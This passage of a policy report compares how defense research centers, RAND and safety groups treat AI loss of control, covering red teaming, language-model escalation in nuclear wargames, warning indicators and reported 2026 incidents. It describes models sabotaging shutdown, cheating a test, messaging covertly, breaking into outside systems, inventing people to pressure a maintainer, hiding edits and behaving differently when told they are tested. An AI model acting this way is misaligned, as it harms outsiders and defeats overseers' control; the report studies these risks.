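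The categories also reflect the project's background in security. They draw on lists of common AI flaws kept by OWASP, a software security organization. Anyone who adopts the code can add other kinds of failure. The paper's sample report describes an attack that extracts part of a commercial model's internal parameters. During the consultations, academics found the term "autonomy" ambiguous because it could mean either a person's freedom to choose or an AI system's ability to do things like copy itself, a difference that would be crucial in a report about loss of control.

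The academics also doubted that people outside a company could tell whether training data, feedback or instructions had caused a problem. This is especially hard with misalignment, because one bad action rarely reveals the goal behind it. If a model conceals its conduct well, people won't notice anything to report.

FLARE-AI was also still a demonstration when it launched. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre said in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that it delivered reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. They were still working on the other connections.

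### Red teams that stop at the model

SEI researchers have also studied how testers look for flaws before anyone reports them. For a 2025 SEI report, a team led by Sinha reviewed 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on traditional cyber red teaming. *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a separate paper by Sinha and colleagues, gives the main result. All of the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, while none of the cyber papers did. The AI red teams also did not report several steps routine in cybersecurity, such as agreeing on the rules with the system's owner, scanning for weaknesses, and breaking in through ordinary software.

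Sinha and colleagues object that this tests a model apart from the system around it. Real attackers use the easiest route, which may not involve the model. The SEI researchers also want testers to connect their attacks to real harm. Much research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, aims to raise the success rate by a few percentage points. Researchers may not ask whether someone could have found the same forbidden information through a web search.

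Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), who are outside the SEI, make a similar criticism in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*. They argue that red teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking but has narrowed to a search for flaws in individual models, neglecting the people and organizations around them. However, the SEI's review covers only published work, and commercial teams may do more than they describe in papers.

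The logistics case shows why the criticism matters for misalignment. A red team that examined the whole system might have found the administrator's password in the old file before the agent did, but one that only sent prompts to the model would never have found it. In its work on System-Theoretic Process Analysis, including its drone exercise, the SEI also treats safety as a property of the system.

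But the SEI's remedy could also lead testing teams to give misalignment a lower priority. Sinha and colleagues want red teams to profile likely attackers using intelligence about real ones, then test the most probable and damaging attacks first. This makes sense for criminals and foreign agencies, because many have left evidence to study. Far less evidence exists of models acting against their operators, so a team that followed the advice strictly might never simulate that threat. The SEI researchers allow tests of speculative threats, especially in research, as long as the testers state their assumptions and follow them closely.

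They also prefer to expand existing cybersecurity institutions to handle AI flaws, and they reject proposals for separate centers. Expansion would be faster and cheaper, and it would help with the many AI failures that are ordinary security failures. But those institutions would have to broaden what they count as a threat, because their current forms and definitions are mostly written for threats with a person behind them.

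### When the software is the adversary

Sinha and colleagues address that gap briefly. They describe growing concern about misaligned systems that act on their own in ways their developers did not intend. They write that this differs from the usual cybersecurity problem because the software is the adversary, but they compare it to insider threats, citing research on AI control (the subject of the control evaluations described earlier). Apollo Research later developed the comparison at much greater length.

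In September 2025, the SEI researchers judged that misaligned systems either "currently appear to pose very little risk" or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. They added that the concern might grow as agents became more capable and did more in the real world. Their judgment was defensible on the evidence at the time, but it quickly became outdated because OpenAI's replay of its own coding tasks showed Astra overreaching in conditions close to everyday use.

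The comparison with insiders could be especially useful at the SEI, whose insider threat center already studies how trusted employees leak, steal and sabotage. It is unclear whether the center now treats AI agents as insiders. The red-teaming paper does not settle this, because it was written by other SEI researchers and draws the parallel only in passing.

The SEI also comes closer than Lincoln to addressing one aspect of irreversible harm. Sinha and colleagues point out that developers can't fix flaws in copies of an open model that others have already downloaded. They therefore recommend layers of protection that don't depend on the model being secure. Such layers limit the damage from a flawed model, but they don't address what to do if a model prevents people from shutting it down.

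Of the two centers, the SEI comes closer to studying loss of control. Its clearest contribution is on the third question, about models that pursue or conceal unintended goals. Its researchers recognize that a model can be the adversary, and its red teams have long experience playing adversaries. The SEI does not appear to have published an exercise in which a red team plays a misaligned frontier model, or a test of whether such a model hides its goals.

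## Escalation by autonomous systems and language models

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. Defense analysts studied it long before AI, and their work on it is closer to frontier AI research than their work on any other subject, because one bad decision in a nuclear crisis could cause irreversible harm. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), from CNA, examines how AI could make nuclear war more or less likely. Researchers elsewhere have since put language models in charge of imaginary states and recorded how often the models chose to use force.

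### Five ways AI could escalate a conflict

Two opposing systems can escalate a conflict by reacting to each other faster than people can follow. Suppose two navies patrol the same strait with armed drone boats programmed to answer any hostile act. One boat jams a radar, the other side's software treats the jamming as the start of an attack, and both fleets are firing before either commander has read the first alert. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, whom McDonnell and colleagues quote, warned in 2019 that the need to fight at machine speed could make unintended escalation more likely. This can happen without misalignment, since each fleet does what its owners programmed it to do. Even if both commanders can switch their boats off, neither will want to do so first while the other side's boats are still firing.

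A false or ambiguous warning can start the same process with only one AI system involved. In one of CNA's examples, a technical fault cuts a headquarters off from several early-warning sensors, and an AI system reports a likely attack. This is a failure of reliability, or of robustness if an enemy caused the confusion. Better training data would help, but crises and wars are rare, so most data come from peacetime. A system trained on peacetime data might learn that a massive cyberattack can justify a nuclear response, but in a war that has already killed thousands, an enemy who switches from missiles to cyberattacks may be trying to de-escalate.

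AI can also shorten the time leaders have to decide, even if every system works perfectly. A country under attack by intercontinental missiles has roughly 30 minutes before the first warheads explode, and its forces need 5 to 15 minutes to carry out an order. If one side uses AI to plan and strike faster, its rivals have to speed up too. A leader who fears losing the country's defenses within minutes may order a nuclear response before learning whether the attack extends beyond a single base.

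People can also trust AI advice too much even when the system has no fault. A leader may rely on a system's comparison of options even though the choice calls for experience and creativity that the system lacks. McDonnell and colleagues add that staff who depend on AI for years may stop noticing its errors and struggle to think of a better option themselves.

Misalignment may matter for the last mechanism, a model's own tendency to recommend force. A model that has learned to value only winning, as CNAS fears, is misaligned if its operators want to avoid a wider war. But a model could also recommend a strike because it is unreliable and its answers vary at random, or because it is following its operators' instructions and those reward aggression. Researchers can't easily distinguish these causes if they record only the recommendation.

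### CNA's study of nuclear operations

The State Department's arms control bureau commissioned the CNA study. CNA published it in April 2023, but the reporting period had ended in February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lewis, who had written the Navy safety plan, was on the team.

The bureau wanted to understand how AI could affect nuclear risks, and CNA turned this into three questions. How do the United States, Russia and China use AI in their nuclear operations? How might their AI-equipped forces interact in a crisis around 2035, and would that raise or lower the risk of nuclear war? What could the US government do about it?

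The team first searched public sources in English, Russian and Mandarin and tabulated the three countries' past and current uses of AI. From this it drew up a hypothetical list of the AI-equipped nuclear forces they might have in 2035. Experts on AI and nuclear weapons then discussed the list at two one-day workshops. The findings are therefore informed hypotheses and do not measure how any AI system behaves.

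CNA counts both escalation and "nuclear mission failure" as nuclear risks. Escalation can come from accidental or unauthorized use, or from a leader's decision to use nuclear weapons. Mission failure means that a country tries to use a nuclear weapon and fails. CNA includes it partly because a failed attack would reveal hostile intent and give the intended victim a strong reason to strike back at once. Many AI safety researchers would probably not list a warhead that misses its target among the dangers of AI.

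CNA also describes errors that pass from one AI system to another. For example, one system might overreact to routine enemy movements and pass its conclusion to a second system that warns the country's leaders. CNA's examples of such "machine-machine interactions" all take place within one country's forces, so they don't cover a rapid exchange like the one between the drone boats. AI could also make military power harder to judge, because the quality of an enemy's software is harder to assess than the number of its tanks. A leader might then start a nuclear war in the false belief that their country would win.

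The study also gives specific ways AI could reduce the danger. AI could help keep unauthorized people away from weapons. It could also help hide missiles and submarines, so leaders would feel less pressure to use them before losing them. Earlier warning and faster transmission of orders would give leaders more time to think. AI might also flag that a routine missile test during a crisis would cross an opponent's red line.

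CNA suggests training an AI adviser to favor de-escalation. McDonnell and colleagues write that during the Cuban Missile Crisis, most of President Kennedy's advisers recommended steps that would have led to nuclear war. Adlai Stevenson and, to a lesser extent, George Ball argued against military action. A future president might have no advisers like them, and an AI system could make their case.

Some uses of AI could either raise or lower the risk of escalation. Better missile defenses, for example, protect a country but might also embolden its leaders to attack. CNA reaches no conclusion about AI's net effect, and its recommendations are correspondingly broad. It proposes managing risks within US nuclear forces, seeking agreements among nuclear powers, reducing the risks of military AI in general, and funding basic research on problems such as trust and interactions between systems. None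 specifies a test that an AI system would have to pass.

Like the Navy plan, the nuclear study treated the AI of its day as narrow, though it noted in a footnote that researchers might develop more flexible systems. CNA considered a system that could develop options and answer a leader's questions an advanced possibility. Ordinary commercial models now do both, so the study's warnings about trust and advice are more urgent than they were in 2023. But its list of technical faults covers only malfunctions, poor data, unsuitable tasks and enemy tampering, and omits systems that pursue or conceal objectives of their own.

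### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early experiment, had each of five models play eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, often suddenly, but nuclear strikes were rare. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now obsolete, so the experiment is mainly useful for its design, which others have reused.

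Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 longer games, totaling 329 turns, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers and simultaneously chose from 30 options each turn, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Models fired tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for battlefield use, in 95 percent of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes the 95 percent as threats, but Payne reports that figure both for games in which the two sides exchanged nuclear signals and for games with actual tactical use.

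No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing badly. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step that the game's simulated accidents turned into all-out war.

Time pressure changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Without a deadline, it rarely used tactical nuclear weapons and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six of eight. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, the result is a reason for caution about CNA's idea of a peace-minded AI adviser, because a model that urges restraint in an unhurried exercise might stop doing so with missiles 30 minutes from impact.

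The rules probably explain some of the aggression. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. The models also received profiles of the leaders they played, one of whom had a high tolerance for risk. Claude often went further than it had announced, but bluffing an opponent in a wargame is different from deceiving one's operators. Payne had no human players, so nobody knows how people would have behaved under these rules.

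*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) avoided such incentives by asking separate multiple-choice questions. The researchers, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios and varied them to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, each answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 percent of the time, while threats made up 8 to 22 percent of answers, depending on the model.

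Part of the gap between the two studies arises because small chances of nuclear use add up over many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, with two players deciding in each turn. If every decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include it. That is still far below 95 percent, so the rules and the models' reactions to each other probably mattered too.

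The answers also varied when a prompt was repeated. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. On 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked only once could get either. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

### Comparisons with people

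*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared older models with national security experts in a US-China wargame. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion among the players or state the team's decision.

A newer study, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026), compared six models with groups of MBA students, giving both the same briefings and choices in four simulated crises, over Greenland, Taiwan, the Middle East and a US wildfire. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 percent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, as the crises developed.

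The comparison covers at most 63 decisions per round, and agreeing with students does not prove good judgment. None of these studies compares recent models with experienced officers in a nuclear crisis, so they can't show whether a model would be more dangerous than the people it advises.

### How much depends on the prompt

One objection to all this research is that the models' choices depend on how researchers write the prompts. The best evidence comes from *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, which reused the 2024 design with a small model, Mistral-7B. When the researchers told the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 percent. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by 48 percent. The researchers conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

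The experiment covered only this model, and some escalation remained under every setting. Officers in a real crisis may also write prompts less carefully, and the answers depend partly on the situation itself. In the CSIS study, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the rate by up to 8 percentage points. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommended a strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. Wording also can't explain why a model answered the same prompt differently between runs when only the order of the options had changed.

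*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) contains what may be the most troubling result for military testers. In 12,800 trials, twenty models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Half of the prompts began with an extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values". The average rating was 20.7 without this sentence and 7.3 with it, and every model's rating fell.

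The models' apparent reasons also changed. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect for 12 models with it. This was mainly because success and public support counted for less, not because every model gave more weight to civilians. Chupilkin doesn't take this as evidence of deception, and the sentence may only have signaled what kind of answer was wanted. Either way, the change is further evidence against relying on tests that are labeled as tests.

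### Human control of nuclear decisions

Another objection is that no state lets a model decide alone. All nine nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Payne writes that nobody proposes giving these decisions to language models.

These commitments are valuable, but they still allow models to influence the warnings and options that leaders receive. They also cover only nuclear weapons, while CNA's analysts assume that the most likely paths to nuclear use involve a major conventional war. In such a war, automated systems may already have helped to sink ships and blind satellites before a president considers a nuclear strike.

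The objection still has merit, because none of these experiments measured whether people who consult a model escalate more than people who don't. Jensen and colleagues leave that question to future research. CNA, with its background in how commanders make decisions, and IDA, which already uses frontier models in wargames, could both study it. Lincoln Laboratory's review covers the escalatory tendencies of language models. It is unclear whether IDA or the SEI has published on escalation, because the searches of their work did not cover the topic.

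### Whether escalation is loss of control

Escalation is mostly a separate risk from loss of control over AI. If a false warning from an AI system leads a president to launch missiles, the president loses control of the crisis because the missiles can't be recalled, even though operators can still switch the system off.

Escalation and loss of control overlap when general-purpose systems fight so fast that nobody can stop them in time, or when a model uses force against orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which 12 models escalated similarly to those in the 2024 experiment. In some of the study's simulations, models disobeyed a supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Outside a simulation, such a strike would be loss of control if the supervisor could not stop it.

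CNA's nuclear study therefore addresses harm that people can't reverse, but not models that resist or mislead their operators. Work on one risk doesn't substitute for work on the other, because the remedies differ. Slower procedures and agreements between nuclear powers could prevent a war that might start even if every model were aligned. Testing for hidden goals would not have stopped the drone boats, because they had no hidden goals.

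## How RAND and civilian safety organizations treat loss of control

The four defense centers mostly touch on loss of control while studying other subjects, but RAND and several civilian organizations study it directly. They ask how anyone would notice that an AI system had escaped its limits, who would declare an emergency, and how people would stop the system. They had to rely mainly on experiments and imagined crises until the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real organizations' computers during tests.

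### RAND's five national security problems

In February 2025, RAND published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with human-level or greater intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Mitre presented the paper's argument to a Senate subcommittee that March (Mitre, 2025).

AGI might suddenly give one country a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves its enemy unable to retaliate in kind. The balance of power might shift toward countries whose armed forces adopt AGI well, whoever invents it. AGI might give people without expertise step-by-step help in making dangerous weapons. It might also act so independently that it becomes an actor in world affairs. The race to build AGI might cause a war, perhaps over an advantage that a rival only appeared to have.

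Loss of control falls under the problem of "artificial entities" with agency. Mitre's example is an AGI with advanced programming skills that "breaks out of the box" and acts across the internet. Such a system might be misaligned and cause harm unintentionally. In the extreme case, its objective gives it a reason to resist being turned off. CNA's Navy plan had postponed roughly this discussion of general AI in 2019.

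Mitre's testimony only outlines the problems. He doesn't estimate how likely they are, and his main advice is to prepare. In his spoken remarks, he told senators that the government should have plans ready for contingencies such as a loss of control. In a later talk, which NSI (2025) summarized, he added that progress on one problem may make another worse. For example, a government rushing to build a wonder weapon might spend less time checking whether the weapon obeys.

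### Planning for an emergency

In July 2025, Somani and colleagues at RAND studied what emergency response plans would need if people failed to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. They found that governments depend on pre-release tests and on monitoring by a model's developer, with few independent checks on either. Experts disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control and which warning signs matter most. Developers' safety frameworks have no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detection may not contain a capable model, and containment may fail if the model gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

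For detection, Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition with agreed criteria, standard benchmarks, and more information sharing, including about who has large amounts of computing power. They also want developers to set and rehearse procedures for passing warnings to people with more authority, and they say governments should consider mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protection. For containment, they recommend that developers prepare fast, flexible measures and that researchers look for better ones.

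They also call for validated safety cases, which would have to address the objections from Khlaaf and Myers West. The other recommendations mostly concern institutions, and a government could act on many of them without first working out how to detect a hidden goal.

Gruetzemacher (2026), of the Transformative Futures Institute, argues that researchers have written extensively about preventing loss of control but very little about what to do once it happens. His framework covers containing and neutralizing the AI system, and preparing infrastructure and institutions to limit the damage.

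### RAND's robot insurgency

RAND has also rehearsed an emergency of this kind in four two-hour exercises, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025). Players took the roles of the president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

The scenario begins with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories. They don't communicate, so their motives are unknown.

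The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. They said an attack by China would be an act of war and would require preempting China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted China in an international coalition, and if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help, so blaming the wrong party in the first week might rule out the right response a week later.

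Some steps made sense no matter who was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centers. But the players doubted that the government could shut down dangerous machines selectively, and they did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first. They wanted shutdown switches, backup systems, a back channel to Beijing, and the ability to analyze an unfamiliar AI model quickly, probably with help from AI companies. Their ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy potentially dangerous machines.

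These results show what the players thought the government lacked. They can't show how likely such an attack is, because the researchers wrote the agents' escape into the script. They also can't show whether the tools the players requested would work. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which players might have some of those tools.

One of the researchers has since examined the feasibility and risks of three drastic responses to a rogue AI that has already spread around the world: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools (Vermeer, 2025, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*).

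A search found no 2026 RAND report devoted to loss of control, although RAND says its AGI center has run hundreds of simulations (*Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*). The newer reports approach the subject less directly. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe ten exercises on AI-designed viruses, in which the main danger is misuse by people. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race to AGI. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for making resilience and risk management central to national AI strategy.

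### Warning levels for loss of control

RAND's exercise starts after the agents have escaped. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, want to recognize the danger earlier. They borrow "indications and warning" from intelligence agencies. In this method, an indicator is a behavior that would be worrying if it occurred, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred. They consider only general-purpose systems, mainly language models and the agents built on them, and leave AGI aside.

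Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized resource acquisition, goal misgeneralization, and gradual drift in a model's behavior. Unauthorized resource acquisition means getting access, permissions or help beyond what the operators allowed, and the logistics agent's login would be an example.

The quality of the evidence varies. In experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs to continue its task. This is a clear example of resisting shutdown, whatever the motive. The evidence for goal misgeneralization is weaker. It includes a study that found security flaws in about 12 percent of more than 7,700 AI-generated files, but the models may have been trying to write secure code and failing, which would make this a reliability problem.

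The scale has five levels above a baseline of zero:

| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern of incidents in real use, two or more indicators in the same system or context, or signs that grow more frequent or sophisticated |
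| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Failed controls, ineffective corrections and harm on a large scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues developed the framework through four closed-door discussions, interviews with experts and two tabletop exercises. In February 2026, they declined to say which level applied at the time.

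### The incidents of summer 2026

The largest incident involved an OpenAI research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found a way to leave one another messages in a shared internal service, and then got onto the internet. In July, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and into part of OpenAI's own research network. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved.

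The agents were trying to pass a very difficult hacking test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. Most agents had already found the correct answer by cheating, but they continued because they wrongly believed OpenAI's grader would also check how they had found it.

OpenAI blames four patterns: cheating to earn rewards, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorization, and agents adopting one another's goals. Complex cheating and unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model.

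An OpenAI team had noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not know how significant these findings were. Their repairs erased the messages, but the agents had rebuilt the message system by July 8. On July 19, a security alert led to the investigation that uncovered the agents' activity. A year earlier, Somani and colleagues had warned that companies lacked clear rules for deciding when an incident was an emergency.

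OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner, they did have internet access, and Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise, according to company statements quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic found these three incidents among 141,006 test runs. A later search of about 481 million transcripts brought the total to four, including one from January that nobody had noticed until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* (2026).

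The UK AI Security Institute had an incident in its tests between July 25 and 28. Its *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

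UK AISI's testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the agents didn't escape from anything. The testers also had not told them to leave outsiders alone, and some instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. But agents misbehaved in some runs even when they had what they needed to solve the task legitimately, so the faulty instructions can't fully explain the misbehavior. The institute could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real.

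### How the incidents rated

On August 6, the institute behind the warning scale rated the incidents Level 2. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) argues that the incidents had moved beyond testing into real systems and all involved acquiring resources without authorization.

This rating is hard to derive from the scale. The same analysis finds deception and manipulation as well as resource acquisition in the UK case. Two indicators in one system are a sign of Level 3, while either three in one case or strategic concealment is a sign of Level 4. But every incident began in a controlled evaluation, which suggests Level 1. An analyst could defend any rating from 1 to 4, depending on whether a test that reaches real systems counts as real use and on how many signs a level requires.

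The rating also came before OpenAI's full report and Anthropic's fourth case. For now, the indicators are useful as a checklist for investigators, but officials who wanted a numerical threshold for emergency powers would need stricter definitions.

### Comparison with defense testing

Defense test and evaluation starts from a product and its intended use. This leads to different choices about what to examine and what to accept as evidence.

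| | Defense test and evaluation | RAND | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System studied | A weapon or other product in its intended use | Possible AGI and highly capable agents | Existing general-purpose models and agents |
| Source of danger | Faults, operators' mistakes and enemies | The AI system itself, or people and states that use it | The model's behavior |
| Party harmed | The mission, the force and bystanders | The country, its economy and the wider world | People, the economy and national security |
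| Evidence accepted | Measurements and realistic trials | Scenarios, exercises and expert judgment | Experiments and documented incidents |

Which systems are tested matters most. OpenAI's research model was not a product, so no military customer would have tested it before it broke into Hugging Face. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore recommends governing how companies use models internally. Better acceptance tests at the Pentagon would help with the models it buys, but they would come too late to address the danger from models in internal use.

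Defense investigators and alignment researchers can trace the same event to different sources of danger. A defense investigator could attribute the Anthropic incidents to a network fault and fix them by closing the connection. An alignment researcher would also ask why the models kept going. The Institute for Security and Technology recounts one run in which Claude reasoned that publishing a harmful software package on the real internet would be an attack and "not okay", then decided that the setting was staged and published it. The package ran on 15 real systems. Closing the connection would have prevented this, but it would not have changed how the model resolved its doubt about whether the setting was real.

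Defense rules consider harm to outsiders, but Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons. Hugging Face was not part of OpenAI's test, and a score based on solved tasks would not have recorded any harm to the company.

The difference over evidence is smaller than it looks. CNA's nuclear study also relied on expert workshops, because nuclear war can't be studied through field trials. Scenarios are a reasonable way to plan for such events, but a testing officer can't use them to determine whether a particular model is fit for use. That requires experiments on the model itself, and OpenAI's findings suggest that records from its training would also help. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a list of research priorities, includes both kinds of work, listing the assessment of loss-of-control risk separately from evaluations of systems and their safety.

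### Whether the scenarios are speculative

Khlaaf and Myers West dismissed claims about models acting on their own as speculative in 2025, and RAND's exercise is open to the same criticism because its designers assumed that agents could spread worldwide, seize factories and stay out of reach, without showing how. Even Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist. RAND's defense, in Girven's words, is that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". That is fair, but preparing for one danger takes money and attention from others, so planners still need some idea of how likely it is.

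The summer's incidents are stronger counterevidence. OpenAI's agents got around technical controls, cooperated without permission and attacked an outside company, without a person directing them to. The company called this a "warning shot". The incidents also suggest the record is incomplete. In July, CNAS warned that companies may not report every incident they find, and Anthropic's January case shows a company can miss one for months.

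Skeptics accept these facts but interpret them differently. "Was this really running amok? No," the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward told Scientific American. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are almost inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. On this view, the agents were pursuing a high test score through poorly secured networks, and the remedy is better engineering.

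The evidence supports part of this reading. None of the accounts describes agents seeking power for its own sake. OpenAI's agents did not copy themselves out of the company's computers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), so OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening. The incident was probably a deviation under the grades that Stix and colleagues propose. But OpenAI failed to constrain the agents for weeks, even after its first repairs, and a system can do serious damage in that time without seeking power.

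The incidents therefore lend credibility to the first half of RAND's scenario, in which agents attack real systems and the victims can't tell who is responsible. They provide much less support for the second half, in which agents spread beyond anyone's reach. The question of blame, which divided RAND's players, came up almost exactly as it had in the exercise. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it, and learned the answer only because OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

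## Why the centers' work differs from RAND's and the safety organizations'

None of the four centers appears to have published anything like RAND's robot insurgency exercises. Their sponsors might not have asked for such work, or might care more about deploying AI quickly. The centers might lack money for subjects that no sponsor has chosen, or lack access to frontier models and to people who can examine them. They might also have done the work and kept it secret.

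Comparing the four centers with RAND and Los Alamos National Laboratory helps to test these explanations. RAND runs three defense FFRDCs and has published on loss of control. Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, is also an FFRDC, though the Department of Energy sponsors it. Researchers there warned about rogue AI in November 2025. An explanation that also applies to RAND or Los Alamos can't be sufficient by itself. But these two cases can't confirm an explanation, because both organizations differ from the four centers in many ways.

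### What sponsors control

A defense FFRDC's primary sponsor must approve all of its work before the work goes on contract, according to Gallo (2026) in the Congressional Research Service report *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. An IDA analyst who wanted to test whether AI agents hide their goals would therefore need a sponsor who wanted the answer, or money that IDA could spend as it chose. The Defense Department's university affiliated research centers, which are similar organizations, get less active oversight from the department and have more freedom to compete for outside contracts.

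A center could also study frontier AI for an organization other than its sponsor, but *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* allows such work only when the private sector doesn't offer it. That condition is hard to meet because Apollo Research and other private groups already test models for hidden goals. A center would have to show that it could do something they can't, perhaps by using classified data.

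The condition allows some work for sponsors outside the Department of Defense. About 8 percent of the federal research money IDA's main center spent in fiscal year 2025 came from other agencies, and the State Department commissioned CNA's nuclear study.

Other rules favor continuity. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a sponsoring agreement lasts up to five years, and the sponsor can renew it after a review. Long relationships are meant to attract good staff and keep them familiar with the sponsor's needs. They also give a center reason to hire for its sponsor's existing needs. Some members of Congress have questioned whether FFRDCs do too much outside their original purpose, known as "mission creep". A center that moved from testing drones to studying rogue AI might face that criticism.

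Research at FFRDCs has also become more practical. Gallo reports that basic research fell from 38 percent of their federally funded work in fiscal year 2007 to 21 percent in 2024, while applied research rose from 25 to 40 percent. These figures cover all FFRDCs, from astronomy observatories to weapons laboratories, so they may not describe the four centers well. Applied research could include safety tests of frontier models.

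Congress has at times capped the staff time that the department may buy from its FFRDCs. Under a cap, each new subject takes staff time from an existing one. It is unclear how tight any current cap is, or how much the four centers can spend on research they choose themselves. Those figures would show how much a center can study subjects its sponsor hasn't requested.

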